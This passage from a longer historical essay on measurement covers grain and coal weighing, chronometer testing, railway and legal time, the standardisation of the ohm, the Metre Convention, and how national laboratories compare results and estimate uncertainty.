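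Weighing left little room for argument over how a measure was filled. Velkar describes the "pay or be paid" contracts of the grain trade in *How Did Markets Manage Measurement Issues?* (2008). The buyer and seller agreed a weight per measure, and whoever gained from a difference on delivery compensated the other. If the wheat in the table was sold at 63 lb a bushel but weighed only 5,719 lb on delivery, the buyer would pay £31.77 instead of £35. If the seller had shaken the tubs and delivered 6,294 lb, the buyer would pay £34.97, which is the same price of £5.56 per 1,000 lb.

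But millers and dealers also judged wheat by the weight of a bushel, because dense wheat generally made better bread. The filling still mattered for that purpose, since grain poured from a greater height packs more closely and seems denser. In *Measurement Systems as Market Foundations* (2009), Velkar cites experiments from around 1830 in which the choice between a roller and a flat ruler changed the weight of a bushel by as much as six pounds. The Board of Trade later found a difference of only six ounces. With results so far apart, an agreed weight per bushel meant little unless the parties also agreed how to fill the measure.

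### Trade bodies and private measurers

The London coal trade shows how little an accurate unit can do by itself. Ships loaded coal in the north-east by weight and unloaded it in London by volume, in heaped measures. The units had been stable for a long time, and Velkar finds that the heaps caused much more variation than the conversion from weight to volume. Public officials called meters were supposed to watch the measuring, but the City's own records list some who were drunk, absent or giving short measure. The system also cost the City more than it earned, with a loss of £666 in 1829 on revenue of £4,962.

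In 1831 Parliament abolished London's public coal meters and the heaped measure, and required merchants to sell coal by weight. Within months the merchants appointed private meters, sharing the cost, and they employed them for the rest of the century. They trusted the pound, but each merchant still wanted someone with no stake in the sale to watch the weighing.

With wheat, the difficulty was deciding what to measure. By 1880 Britain imported about eight times as much wheat as farmers sold in its domestic markets, and a miller could not inspect a field in Argentina or India. The London Corn Trade Association, a merchants' body in which millers later gained a voice, began to grade imports after 1878. It judged Argentine wheat mostly by density and Indian wheat by impurities. Each year it set a "fair average quality" for each place's crop, allowing for that season's weather and the handling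 at the port, and buyers compared cargoes with that standard. Drawing fewer distinctions between cargoes reduced disputes. Millers still ran their own tests for what the grades missed. Even at the end of the century, they knew of no satisfactory way to measure the "strength" of flour except by baking with it.

Traders sometimes preferred confusion. In the 1870s British wire makers used at least 45 different gauges, so "No. 25" could mean several thicknesses. Some manufacturers won orders by supplying thicker wire than the customer expected for a given number, because thick wire was cheaper to make. Thomas Hughes, who published a book on wire gauges in 1879, came across a customer whose gauge had a No. 24 notch the size of an ordinary No. 25, so he could buy No. 25 wire at the No. 24 price and save £4 10s per ton. Although everyone agreed on the length of an inch, the Board of Trade had to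 arbitrate between manufacturers and large buyers before they accepted a single legal gauge in the early 1880s.

Velkar concludes that a uniform set of units did not remove the need for other market institutions. His cases support this, but he chose trades with well-known disputes, so they can't show how often a uniform unit was enough. Uniform units still mattered, because a "pay or be paid" contract works only if both sides use the same pound, and the final wire gauge was a list of thicknesses in fractions of an inch.

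### What the numbers show

Much of British trade ignored the legal units for decades. Whiteley quotes an 1878 report that dealers sold wheat in nearly fifty different ways, and that in one county a "stone" could mean more than thirty different weights. Parliament had banned local measures over forty years earlier, but courts had made the ban easier to avoid by accepting any multiple of the legal pound. An iron merchant could lawfully sell by a "long weight" ton of 2,400 lb, although the legal ton was 2,240 lb. Whiteley adds that nobody had ever enforced the penalty for selling by heaped measure.

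The way farmers sold wheat did change. Velkar compared corn inspectors' reports from the same 136 market towns in 1834 and 1878, and found that the share of towns selling wheat by weight, or by a bushel of stated weight, rose from about two-fifths to more than half. All the towns were subject to the law, so the comparison can't separate the effect of inspection from that of railways, larger mills and foreign grain. It also measures what contracts specified, and a town could change its contracts without its tubs becoming more accurate.

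Counts of the short weights inspectors found before and after 1835 would be better evidence of what inspection achieved. Historians have paid more attention to how Parliament chose the units. Velkar wrote in 2008 that very little work existed on how the imperial measures affected the economy, and almost none on who gained or lost.

The effect of metric units on trade is just as hard to isolate, because governments often introduced them along with other reforms. Italy offers a rare chance to separate these effects because its regions joined the unified state at different dates around 1860. Research on the unification uses those dates and a model that predicts trade from the size of two places and the distance between them. It attributes an increase in trade of about 35% to the new common currency, not to the new units of measurement. Metric units may still have helped trade by some smaller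 amount, or only after people had learned to use them.

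## From ships' chronometers to legal time, 1760 to the 1940s

Surveyors such as Delambre and Méchain could fix a position on land by sighting on church towers, but sailors in mid-ocean had no landmarks. They could find their latitude from the height of the sun at noon. Longitude, their position east or west, was much harder to find, and the most convenient method turned out to be using a very accurate clock.

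### Finding longitude with a clock

The Earth turns through 360 degrees in 24 hours, or one degree every four minutes, so a place where noon comes four minutes later than in another is one degree of longitude further west. If a clock keeping Greenwich time reads 2.20 p.m. when the sun is at its highest over a ship, the ship is 140 minutes behind Greenwich and therefore at 35 degrees west. Navigators also had to correct for the sun, which runs up to about a quarter of an hour fast or slow over the year. *Mean time*, which a steady clock can keep, smooths out that variation. A town's *local mean time* depends on its longitude.

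An error of four minutes in a ship's clock puts the calculated longitude off by one degree, which is 60 nautical miles at the equator. In 1714 Parliament offered £20,000 for a method of finding longitude to within half a degree at the end of a voyage to the West Indies. On a six-week passage, a clock could therefore be wrong by no more than two minutes in total, or less than three seconds a day, on a rolling ship that sailed from cold weather into heat.

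John Harrison, a carpenter who taught himself clockmaking, built three large sea clocks and then, by 1759, a watch about 13 centimetres across. The watch was off by about five seconds on a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62. The Board of Longitude, which judged the prize, suspected luck and asked for another trial. The error on the way to Barbados in 1764 was about 39 seconds in 47 days, or less than ten nautical miles. The Board then wanted proof that other people could make such a watch, so Harrison had to explain the design, and another clockmaker, Larcum Kendall, copied it. James Cook took the copy on his second voyage in 1772 and came to rely on it.

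The Royal Observatory at Greenwich tested Harrison's original watch in 1766–67. Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, reported that it could not be trusted to keep longitude within a degree over six weeks. Harrison thought the test unfair, partly because Maskelyne favoured a rival method that used the moon as a clock.

### Testing chronometers at Greenwich and Liverpool

London makers were soon selling ships' timekeepers, called *chronometers*. They were expensive, and for decades the navy had few of them. In 1821 the Admiralty made the Astronomer Royal, John Pond, its Superintendent of Chronometers, and the Observatory soon stored most of the government's timepieces, according to *'A Place for Managing Government Chronometers'* (2013). Pond had to find agents to adjust them at the dockyards and replace any that failed. Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of John Pond* describes letters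 about whether an officer or an accident was to blame for a breakdown. Allen's argument that better clocks let the Admiralty check its captains' stories depends on this supply of instruments as well as on Harrison's invention, which came about sixty years earlier.

The Observatory also ran trials to decide which chronometers the navy should buy. According to an 1850 account in Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words* (reproduced by Dickens Journals Online), makers sent in their best instruments each January, and two people noted each one's *rate*, the time it gained or lost in a day. A captain could correct for a steady rate, for example by subtracting five minutes after sixty days if the chronometer gained five seconds every day. A changing rate was dangerous because he could not know about it. The staff therefore tested the instruments at ordinary temperatures for some months, then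 in a heated room, and finally in a tray above the stove.

The Observatory published a ranking based on two figures, the difference between a chronometer's highest and lowest weekly rates and its largest change from one week to the next. George Airy, Pond's successor, added the first figure to twice the second. Suppose one chronometer gained 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9 seconds over five successive weeks, and another gained 3, 4, 9, 8 and 9. Both have a range of six seconds. The first chronometer's largest change between weeks is two seconds, so it scores 10. The second's is five seconds, so it scores 16. The lower score is better, since a gradual change causes smaller errors in a navigator's reckoning than a sudden one.

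The navy bought the chronometers that performed best. The maker Porthouse submitted one that was tested from April 1823 to March 1825 and then served the navy for 112 years, according to Royal Museums Greenwich. Other makers received certificates, which brought them customers from merchant shipping.

Merchant captains had no such tests until Liverpool began offering them in the 1840s. In *On the Importance of Testing Chronometers Before They Are Used at Sea* (1857), John Hartnup, who ran the Liverpool Observatory, gave twenty days of results for four chronometers there. All four looked equally good, but three were unfit for sea.

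| Chronometer | Daily rate during the test | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | Gained 0.1 seconds at first and 2.4 by the end | New balance spring |
| No. 2 | Lost about 2 to 3 seconds near 55°F and nearly 12 at 84°F | Poor adjustment for temperature |
| No. 3 | Gained anything from 0.2 to 6.1 seconds at much the same temperature | Unknown until a maker took it apart |
| No. 4 | Gained 0.2 to 0.8 seconds at all temperatures up to 84°F | No fault |

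If a captain had checked No. 2 in a cool English spring and then spent thirty days in the tropics, the chronometer would have lost nine extra seconds a day without his knowing. The total error of four and a half minutes would have placed his calculated position at the equator more than 67 nautical miles east of the true one. Once the fault showed up in the table of results, a competent maker could fix it for a few shillings. Faults could also mask each other. On a first voyage, the gain from a new spring sometimes cancelled the loss from heat, and captains later complained that the chronometer had never gone well since.

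Hartnup thought that as long as merchant captains bought untested chronometers, makers would improve only the ones they sent to Greenwich, much as Barzel's imaginary rope maker strengthens only the end that customers will test. A maker who had sold a chronometer to the Admiralty could trade on that reputation, which until recently had been the merchant captain's only guarantee. Hartnup wanted mariners to learn enough about chronometers to recognise a good one, because otherwise makers had little reason to supply it.

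In 1859 Hartnup told the port authority that captains in Liverpool's northern docks seldom brought their chronometers to the Observatory. Instead, they walked there with a pocket watch, took the time from the Observatory's clock, and rated their chronometers by the watch, according to *Getting the right time* (2020). Hartnup proposed moving the port's *time ball* closer to the northern docks. A time ball was a large ball that dropped down a mast at a fixed moment each day, so that officers on board could check a chronometer without carrying it ashore. Greenwich had used one since 1833.

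### Railway time in Britain

On land, few people needed to know the time in another town, but the Post Office did. After it began sending mail by coach in 1784, it gave each guard a locked timepiece, usually set to London time, and a printed bill showing how long every stage should take. According to The Postal Museum, a guard who arrived late had to account for the extra minutes. The lock prevented guards from hiding a delay by moving the hands back.

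Railways made differences in local time matter to many more people. Bristol's local time is about ten minutes behind Greenwich's. In a timetable that used local times, a four-hour train from London to Bristol would seem to take three hours and fifty minutes, and the return journey four hours and ten. The companies also had to decide how far the public could hold them to a timetable. One director reportedly refused to give train times to the publisher George Bradshaw because it would "tend to make punctuality a sort of obligation" (Marsden, *Bradshaw's railway timetables 1839*).

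In November 1840 the Great Western Railway ordered its stations and timetables to use London time. Emily Akkermans, a curator at Royal Museums Greenwich, notes that trains between Liverpool and London ran on Liverpool time going south and London time coming back. In 1845 Henry Booth of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway unsuccessfully petitioned Parliament for a uniform time. On 22 September 1847 the Railway Clearing House, through which railway companies settled their accounts, recommended that they all adopt Greenwich time. Nearly all had done so by January 1848, according to *History of legal time in Britain*.

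A town could now have one time at the station and another in the marketplace. The clockmaker Benjamin Lewis Vulliamy had proposed in 1845 that clocks show both, with a gilt minute hand for London time and a steel one for local time. Most of the civil engineers who discussed the idea thought it simpler to show only Greenwich time. Some towns fitted two minute hands, and the clock on Bristol's Corn Exchange still has them. In Exeter the Dean was reluctant to change the cathedral clock, which had always been the city's main timekeeper, according to Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *When was Greenwich Mean Time established?*. But by the mid-1850s nearly all public clocks in Britain showed Greenwich time.

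From 1852 a clock at the Observatory sent time signals by telegraph to Lewisham station, and the railways passed them on to other towns. Astronomers corrected the clock by noting when known stars crossed the north-south line through Greenwich, much as inspectors corrected shop weights against a better standard.

Railways also threatened the Observatory, the source of Greenwich time. For some observations, astronomers looked at a star's reflection in a trough of mercury, which trembled when trains passed. *Tremoring transits* (Gillin, 2019) describes a mid-1830s plan for a railway tunnel 850 feet from the Observatory. Airy had trains run near his instruments on another line and could detect the tremor at up to 1,100 feet. At 750 feet he could not observe at all. After the navy found similar effects near Liverpool, the Admiralty pressed the company, which gave up the route in 1836. The South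 Eastern Railway proposed lines nearby again in the 1840s and 1860s, and suggested moving the Observatory, although the railway's own wires had carried the time signals since 1852. Private companies did most to spread Greenwich time, but they did not pay the full cost of producing it and would probably have disrupted the Observatory's work if the government had let them.

### Ten o'clock in Dorchester

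The law had not changed with the clocks. In *Curtis v March* (1858), a court in Dorchester was due to sit at ten o'clock, and the judge began when the courtroom clock, which kept Greenwich time, showed ten. The defendant was absent and lost the case, then arrived shortly afterwards and objected that it was not yet ten by the town's time.

Dorchester lies about 2.4 degrees west of Greenwich, so its local time is almost ten minutes behind. Someone due in court at ten who arrived at 10.05 by the courtroom clock, which kept Greenwich time, would have been nearly five minutes early by local time. The Court of Exchequer sided with the defendant and held that legal time was local mean time. The same rule worked against people east of Greenwich. In Norwich, where local time is about five minutes ahead, someone who arrived at exactly ten by railway time would have been legally five minutes late.

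For the next 22 years, the time most British people used was not the legal time. In the 1860s a magazine writer noted that railway time was "gradually beating local time" and that the law would have to choose between them (the article is held by Dickens Journals Online). The Post Office told its offices in England and Scotland to use only Greenwich time from 22 July 1872. In May 1880 a magistrates' clerk complained in *The Times* that Greenwich time was still not the legal time, though it was used almost throughout England.

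The UK Parliament's *Statutes (Definition of Time) Act, 1880* resolved the uncertainty over legal time that August in a single sentence. Any time given in a statute, deed or other legal document would mean Greenwich time in Great Britain and Dublin time in Ireland, unless the document stated otherwise. Its title described it as an Act "to remove doubts", which was accurate because few clocks needed altering. British law still refers to Greenwich mean time, although since 1972 official time signals have followed atomic clocks with occasional leap seconds.

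The companies could move first because each controlled its own trains, clocks and staff, and gained from uniform time as soon as its network adopted it. A court had to deal with people who had never agreed to follow the railway's clock. Parliament had little reason to act until the conflict between railway time and local time produced a dispute, and by 1880 it could adopt a rule that most people already followed. Its ban on local weights had been far less successful, as the many kinds of "stone" still in use in 1878 suggest. Part of the reason may be that dealers could profit from an unusual measure, while nobody made money from keeping a different time.

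### The American railways and the Meridian Conference

The United States followed a similar order. In 1875 its railways used about 75 different times, six of them in St. Louis alone. William Allen, who edited a railway guide and was secretary of the companies' timetable convention, arranged for the railways to change together at noon on the 75th meridian on 18 November 1883. The new system had five zones, each an hour wide, and many cities soon adopted it, according to *The adoption of a Prime Meridian*. Congress made the zones federal law only in 1918, when it also introduced daylight saving.

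The International Meridian Conference, which 41 delegates from 25 countries attended in Washington in October 1884, also followed existing practice when it recommended Greenwich as zero longitude. Any north-south line would have worked, but charts and almanacs are expensive to replace, so it made sense to choose the line that most ships already used. Sandford Fleming, a Canadian railway engineer, had estimated in 1879 that 65% of the world's ships, with 72% of the tonnage, used Greenwich. Paris came second with 10% of ships, and Cadiz third with 5%.

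Johnston (2018), in *The Construction of Modern Timekeeping in the Anglo-American World, 1876-1913*, argues that professional norms shaped time reform more directly than railways and telegraphs did. The recommendations of the 1884 International Meridian Conference fit that argument quite well. The delegates proposed a universal day for scientific and other purposes, but said that it should not interfere with local time, and they did not recommend time zones. The modern zones emerged as one country after another chose a time that was usually a whole number of hours from Greenwich.

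Governments were slow to act on the recommendations. Japan was the only one to do much in the 1880s, adopting a time nine hours ahead of Greenwich at the start of 1888. France held out until 1911, when it passed a law that avoided naming Greenwich by defining French time as Paris time minus nine minutes and 21 seconds. By then France was already broadcasting time signals from the Eiffel Tower and wanted other countries to use them. French charts still measured longitude from Paris. In April 1912 a French ship warned the *Titanic* of ice by telegram, giving Greenwich times but longitudes from Paris. The two meridians are about 2.3 degrees apart, so anyone who read the longitudes as Greenwich ones would have misplaced the ice by more than 100 nautical miles. Nobody at the inquiry blamed the sinking on this, but France moved its nautical documents to the Greenwich meridian from the start of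 1914.

Astronomers were slower still to change. They began their day at noon so that a night's observations would all carry the same date, and the conference hoped they would switch to midnight. The head of the US Naval Observatory ordered the switch in December 1884, with less than a month's notice, but soon had to withdraw the order because so many tables and working habits depended on the old day. The British *Nautical Almanac* kept the noon start until 1925.

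### German station clocks

Germany fits the pattern of practice first and law later less neatly. Zimmer shows in *One clock fits all?* that the southern states gave their railways a regional time from the 1850s and encouraged towns to adopt it, but did not require them to. Bamberg waited ten years to adopt Munich time, although the change was only three minutes, and the busy towns of Kempten and Fürth waited until 1873. Prussia's railways ran on Berlin time from 1872 but used it only internally. Their station clocks showed local time, and guards adjusted their watches by a minute for about every ten miles they travelled east or west.

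In March 1891 Helmuth von Moltke, the general who had led Prussia's armies in the wars of unification, told the German parliament that the country's five railway times were a relic of its former divisions and a military weakness. The chancellor, Leo von Caprivi, replied to such arguments that Germany did not fight a war every day and that most Prussians would find a national time a burden. His deputy said the introduction of the metric system had shown how attached people were to their habits. Two leading astronomers also opposed the change, because most people stayed at home and they thought the railways should deal with a problem that railways had created. The law nevertheless made Central European Time the public time of the whole country from 1 April 1893. In much of Prussia this changed the clocks people lived by, which the British Act of 1880 had hardly done in Britain.

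Until then, German courts had reached much the same answer as the judges in *Curtis v March*. As late as 1890, experts on Prussian procedure advised that courts should go by the clock that local people treated as important. A court in Mühlhausen excused villagers who were a few minutes late because their clocks differed from the town's, which also tended to run fast. In 1849, nine witnesses in Brandenburg faced prison for giving a burglar a false alibi, but they escaped it when it emerged that they had relied on a misleading clock.

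Station clocks let people check other clocks, and someone who had set a pocket watch by one could challenge whoever looked after the church clock. In Augsburg in 1856, residents noticed that the clock on the Perlach tower, which most of the town followed, was about fifteen minutes behind the station's. During a later dispute, one resident insisted that the station clock was wrong, and an inspector confirmed it. In 1898 a Prussian church clock was between ten and twenty minutes out, and the local police had to speak to the clergyman in charge.

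People sometimes set clocks wrong on purpose. After Bamberg changed to Munich time, somebody moved several public clocks forward by a further six to eight minutes so that travellers would not miss their trains. A newspaper complained that tradesmen and schoolchildren no longer knew the time, and that the extra minutes were useless because the walk to the station took a quarter of an hour. Zimmer concludes that standard time never made everyone live by the clock in the same way, even where the law was uniform.

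### Factory clocks and Ogle's evidence

Factories used clocks to control people well before 1880. The historian E. P. Thompson argued in *Time, Work-Discipline, and Industrial Capitalism* (1967) that industrial employers replaced work organised around tasks, such as milking or harvesting, with work paid and policed by the hour. The employer usually owned the clock. Thompson quotes a memoir of factory life in Dundee in which managers put the clocks forward in the morning and back at night, and workers were afraid to carry a watch because employers might dismiss anyone who seemed to know too much about the time.

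An employer who controlled such a clock could dock a worker's pay for being five minutes late, yet take an extra half-hour of work unobserved. A grocer with a light weight had the same advantage, and Parliament responded in a similar way. The Factory Act of 1844 required textile mills to time the hours of women and young people by a public clock, or by another clock in open view that an inspector had approved. An inspector could then prosecute a mill for overworking its staff, using a clock outside the employer's control as evidence. Later in the century the Standard Time Company sold time signals by wire to Lancashire cotton mills and to London pubs, which had legal closing hours.

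The historian Vanessa Ogle disagrees with part of Thompson's account. In an interview published as Shenk's *Booked*, she argues that many people in the early twentieth century did not yet think of time as abstract, separate from the sun and the day's tasks. Thompson's readers had taken the spread of cheap watches and standard time as evidence that they did. In the debates over daylight saving, workers, officials and legislators commonly believed that if the clocks changed, meals, working hours and even trains would have to move too, to stay at the same "actual" time as before. Workers had accepted factory discipline without thinking of time as uniform, and few business owners campaigned for standard time because they could do without it.

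This seems right about discipline, since a factory needs only one clock that everyone inside follows, even if it differs greatly from the clock in the next town. It doesn't weaken the case for an outside clock as a check on the employer. The Dundee workers lacked a clock that their managers could not change, and any reliable church clock within earshot would have met that need.

Ogle's larger point is that no system of time zones existed outside Europe and North America before the middle of the twentieth century. Ogle suggests that earlier historians missed this because they mostly used the papers of observatories and scientific conferences, where reformers described what they hoped would happen. Government archives show patchy application and a good deal of indifference. Officials often preferred a time that differed from Greenwich by a half-hour, a quarter-hour or twenty minutes, because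 it suited local daylight better. Wars disrupted timekeeping further, as occupying armies set the clocks to suit themselves.

In British India the order of events was almost the reverse of Britain's. The colonial government tried to introduce a time based on Greenwich in the early 1900s, and nationalists in Bombay resisted it for almost fifty years. Elsewhere in the empire the authorities had even less success, Ogle told Penn Today, because it was so hard to get people to observe the new times. Railway passengers in Britain had a reason to follow the new time, because they wanted to catch their trains. Uniform hour-wide zones became usual only with the Second World War and the growth of aviation, after the movement that had campaigned for them had largely disappeared.

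## Electrical units, the Metre Convention and national laboratories, 1861 to 2019

The telegraph wires that carried Greenwich time to the railways also gave engineers a new quantity to measure, *resistance*, which is how strongly a wire opposes an electric current. Resistance grows with a wire's length, so an engineer who knows the resistance of one mile of undersea cable can work out from shore how far away a fault lies.

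### Cable faults and the ohm

Undersea cables often failed where seawater leaked through the insulation and let the current escape. Suppose a 500-mile cable has a resistance of 5 ohms a mile, and an engineer on one shore measures 900 ohms between the cable and the sea. Dividing by five puts the leak 180 miles out. But the leak has some resistance of its own, so a colleague on the far shore measures too, and gets 2,000 ohms. The leak adds the same amount to both readings, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The difference of 1,100 ohms means the leak is 220 miles farther from the second shore than from the first, which puts it 140 miles from the first and 360 from the second. A repair ship that relied on the first reading would have searched 40 miles from the damage.

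The two engineers also need the same ohm. If the second engineer's unit were 2% too small, the far reading would be 2,040 and the ship would search four miles from the leak.

In the 1850s telegraph engineers had no common unit of electrical resistance. Some used the resistance of a length of copper wire, but in 1857 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, found that commercial copper varied widely in how well it conducted, so this was not a reliable unit. Buyers could hold a manufacturer to a specified resistance only if both sides measured it in the same way. The Atlantic cable of 1858 failed within weeks, and a cable through the Red Sea, on which the British government had guaranteed investors a return, failed soon afterwards. An official inquiry concluded in 1861 that proper investigation beforehand could have prevented such failures.

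That year the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee on electrical standards. Its members included Thomson, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin and, soon afterwards, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. They had to consider a strong rival proposal from the German engineer and manufacturer Werner Siemens, who had suggested using the resistance of a column of mercury one metre long and one square millimetre in cross-section, at the freezing point of water. Mercury is easy to purify, so any good laboratory could make the unit from this description without needing a copy.

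Thomson wanted a unit of resistance based on length, mass and time. Electrical measurements would then be consistent with measurements of energy, so an engineer could calculate how much heat a given current would produce in a given resistance. To find such a unit, Maxwell, Jenkin and a colleague spun a coil of wire in the Earth's magnetic field. This produced a current in the coil, which turned a small magnet hanging at its centre. A stronger field would have produced a larger current, but it would also have held the magnet more firmly, so the strength of the field cancelled out. They could therefore calculate the coil's resistance from its size, its speed and the angle of the magnet.

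*Standardization of the Ohm as a Unit of Electrical Resistance, 1861-1867* reports that the committee chose a multiple of the theoretical unit that suited telegraph engineers, had coils of precious-metal wire made in 1865, and offered copies for sale. The committee used several metals so that a change in one kind of coil could be detected by comparing it with the others. The unit was named the "ohm" in 1872. Bruce Hunt's *Imperial Science* (2021) describes how the coils became part of quality control in the cable industry. Manufacturers aimed to make a cable that was in effect a chain of standard ohms laid end to end, and to record the properties of each part.

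The historian Simon Schaffer has argued that the British unit's victory over Siemens's mercury column was not inevitable, and Graeme Gooday agrees in *The Morals of Measurement* (2004). Siemens's unit was simpler to describe, and Thomson and his allies had to persuade people that the link to energy was worth having. Britain's large share of the cable business presumably helped their case, since the firms that laid the cables took the coils and testing methods with them.

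In the early 1880s Lord Rayleigh, Maxwell's successor at Cambridge, found that the committee's ohm was about 1.3% too small. This had hardly affected cable engineers, who could locate a fault at sea correctly as long as they used the same coil that had measured the cable in the factory. But engineers were beginning to sell electric light and power, and a wrong ohm would make their energy calculations wrong by a similar amount. An international congress in Paris in 1881 kept the British definition and chose Siemens's mercury column as the physical standard. Scientists then worked out how long the column had to be, settling on 106 centimetres in 1884 and 106.3 in 1893. Unlike the makers of the metre, they changed the size of the unit to match its definition, probably because the error was some sixty times larger and the electrical industry was still young.

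### The Metre Convention and its Bureau

Governments organised the metre by treaty rather than leaving it to spread by sale and persuasion, as the ohm did. Scientists outside France wanted accurate copies of the platinum bar in the French archives, and some objected to depending on one government for them. On 20 May 1875 seventeen states signed the Metre Convention, which created BIPM, a laboratory that the members would jointly own and fund, on a site France provided at Sèvres, outside Paris. Britain joined in 1884. A General Conference of member states votes on the definitions of units, and a committee of experts supervises the laboratory between conferences.

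In 1889 the first General Conference adopted a new platinum-iridium metre bar and kilogram, and distributed near-identical copies to the members by lot. BIPM kept the originals. Joint ownership made it easier for governments to accept a foreign standard. By contrast, France still avoided naming Greenwich when it changed its law on time in 1911.

BIPM now compares national standards more than it distributes units. In minutes BIPM published of a March 2026 meeting, its director explained why a central laboratory is useful for this. Some standards are hard to transport. In radiation measurement, comparisons among many laboratories take several years, while a laboratory that compares its standard directly with BIPM's usually has a result within months. For voltage, BIPM has the only transportable quantum standard, which its staff can take to a national laboratory to test that laboratory's own.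 But some countries pay to keep independent standards even where sharing would be cheaper, partly for reasons of sovereignty. Independent standards also provide a backup if the central one fails.

### The first national laboratories

Germany founded the first large national measurement laboratory, the Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt, in Berlin in 1887. Siemens, whose unit had been passed over in favor of the ohm, donated the land and campaigned for the government to pay for the rest. He thought German industry needed research that no single firm would fund, and that manufacturers needed an impartial body to certify their instruments. The laboratory measured radiation from hot objects, partly to find a standard for the brightness of lamps. In 1900 these measurements led Max Planck to the constant that now defines the kilogram.

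Britain founded the National Physical Laboratory in 1900. Its first director, Richard Glazebrook, had been secretary of the British Association's committee on electrical standards. The United States founded the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, in 1901, after instrument makers and scientists complained that they had to send equipment to Europe for certification.

Each laboratory keeps its country's reference standards and calibrates other laboratories' standards against them. The National Physical Laboratory stresses that such bodies can work with competing companies without having a stake in which one wins. London's coal merchants had paid private meters to weigh coal for the same reason. A meter needed only a good scale and a good reputation, while a national electrical laboratory needed expensive equipment and physicists to run it. A trade association was unlikely to pay for research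 that its members' rivals could use for free.

### Accreditation and the 1999 arrangement

A national laboratory can't calibrate every factory's gauges, so most of the work goes to commercial laboratories. Australia set up the first national body to accredit them in 1947, and Britain began a calibration scheme in 1966. Assessors visit a laboratory, watch the staff at work, check the calibration certificates of its instruments and often bring a test object whose value they already know. They can suspend a laboratory's accreditation for a particular type of measurement while leaving the rest in place.

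A German exporter might still have its gauges calibrated in a chain that ended in Berlin or Braunschweig, then find that an American customer wanted one that ended at NIST. Calibrating everything twice would have cost money and given the customer almost no new information. On 14 October 1999 the directors of national laboratories from 38 countries signed the *Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, under which each agreed to recognise the others' measurement standards and calibration certificates.

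For its claims to be accepted, a laboratory that signs must also take part in comparisons, run a documented quality system and submit a list of the measurements it offers, with the uncertainty of each. Experts from other laboratories review the list before BIPM publishes it in an open database. Because the arrangement is an agreement among laboratories, a government regulator can still refuse a foreign certificate, though it is harder to give a technical reason for refusing.

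The bodies in this system check each other as follows.

| Body | What it does | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| General Conference | Votes on the definitions of units | Member states, which each have a vote |
| BIPM | Compares national standards and calculates world time | National laboratories, which compare its standards with theirs |
| National laboratory | Keeps a country's standards and calibrates for others | Other national laboratories |
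| Accreditation body | Judges whether laboratories are competent | Accreditation bodies from other countries |
| Accredited laboratory | Calibrates instruments for firms and inspectors | Assessors from the accreditation body |

No national laboratory has a perfect instrument, so the laboratories check one another through comparisons that can expose an error in any of them.

### How laboratories compare results

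A comparison of one-kilogram weights would go roughly as follows.

1. One laboratory acts as the pilot. It chooses a stable steel weight, measures it and writes the rules.
2. The weight travels from one laboratory to the next. Each measures it by its usual method and reports a mass and an uncertainty to the pilot, without seeing the other results.
3. The pilot measures the weight again at intervals, in case a knock or a fingerprint has changed it on the way.
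4. If a result looks odd, the pilot asks the laboratory to check its arithmetic but does not tell it whether the result is too high or too low. The laboratory can then correct a slip in its calculations but can't adjust its answer to match the others.
5. The pilot calculates a reference value, often an average that gives more weight to results with smaller uncertainties, and publishes each laboratory's difference from it.

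The usual score compares that difference with the uncertainty:

E = (lab value − reference value) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

U_lab and U_ref are the uncertainties of the laboratory's value and the reference value, both at about 95% confidence. The denominator combines them by the same square-root rule that applies to a chain of shop weights. The laboratory agrees with the reference if E lies between −1 and 1. This simple form assumes that the laboratory's own result did not help set the reference value.

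Suppose a laboratory reports that the weight is 120 micrograms (µg) heavier than a kilogram, with an uncertainty of 50 µg. The reference value is 50 µg above a kilogram, with an uncertainty of 30 µg. The difference is 70 µg and the combined uncertainty is √(50² + 30²), or about 58 µg, so E is 1.2 and the laboratory has failed.

The laboratory then has to look for the cause, and air is a likely one. A steel kilogram is larger than a platinum-iridium kilogram, so the surrounding air buoys it up by about 94 milligrams more. Anyone comparing the two has to correct for this using the air's temperature, pressure and humidity, and a thermometer that is wrong by a fifth of a degree would shift the result by more than 60 µg. Repeating the weighing a hundred times with that thermometer would not reveal the error, because it would shift every result by nearly the same amount.

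If the laboratory finds no fault, it can state a larger uncertainty. If it had stated 100 µg instead of 50, E would have been 0.67. It could still stay in business, since OIML allows an uncertainty of 170 µg for even the finest class of one-kilogram weight. A laboratory could pass every comparison by claiming a very large uncertainty, but its customers would see the figure and could go elsewhere.

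A single failure can also be bad luck. If laboratories state their uncertainties correctly at 95% confidence, about one result in twenty should fall outside the limits. When twelve laboratories with independent errors take part, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A failure therefore leads first to an investigation, and metrologists pay more attention to a laboratory that fails repeatedly or always errs in the same direction.

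### Youden and the distance to the Sun

W. J. Youden, a statistical consultant at the National Bureau of Standards, suspected that scientists' stated uncertainties were too small. In a 1968 address he listed fifteen measurements of the average distance from the Earth to the Sun, made between 1895 and 1961, each with its author's estimated range for the true value. Each value after the first fell outside the range given for the one before it. *Statistics and the Question of Standards* (Stigler, 1996) reprints the list.

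For example, an 1895 measurement put the distance from the Earth to the Sun at between 93.20 and 93.35 million miles, and the next, in 1901, gave 92.83 million. In 1961 a group at the California Institute of Technology gave a range of 92.955 to 92.957 million, and Soviet scientists then reported 92.813 million. The modern value is about 92.956 million miles. Only two of the fifteen ranges include it, the California range and one from 1950.

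Youden's test is a little strict, because the newer measurement could be the wrong one or have a wide range of its own. The comparison formula allows for both. If the stated ranges are 95% uncertainties, eleven of the fourteen neighbouring pairs still disagree, when fewer than one should. Some authors may have meant their ranges more loosely, but seven pairs would disagree even if every range were twice as wide.

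Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, had already pointed to a cause. Scientists often estimated their error from repeated observations under carefully controlled conditions. Repetition shows how much the results scatter, but a fault that is present every time, such as the bad thermometer, does not add to the scatter. Careful control can make matters worse by keeping the fault constant. Another laboratory with different equipment is likely to have different faults, so a comparison can reveal what repetition can't. Youden thought experimenters could also look for these faults themselves, for instance by changing parts of the apparatus to see whether the result changed.

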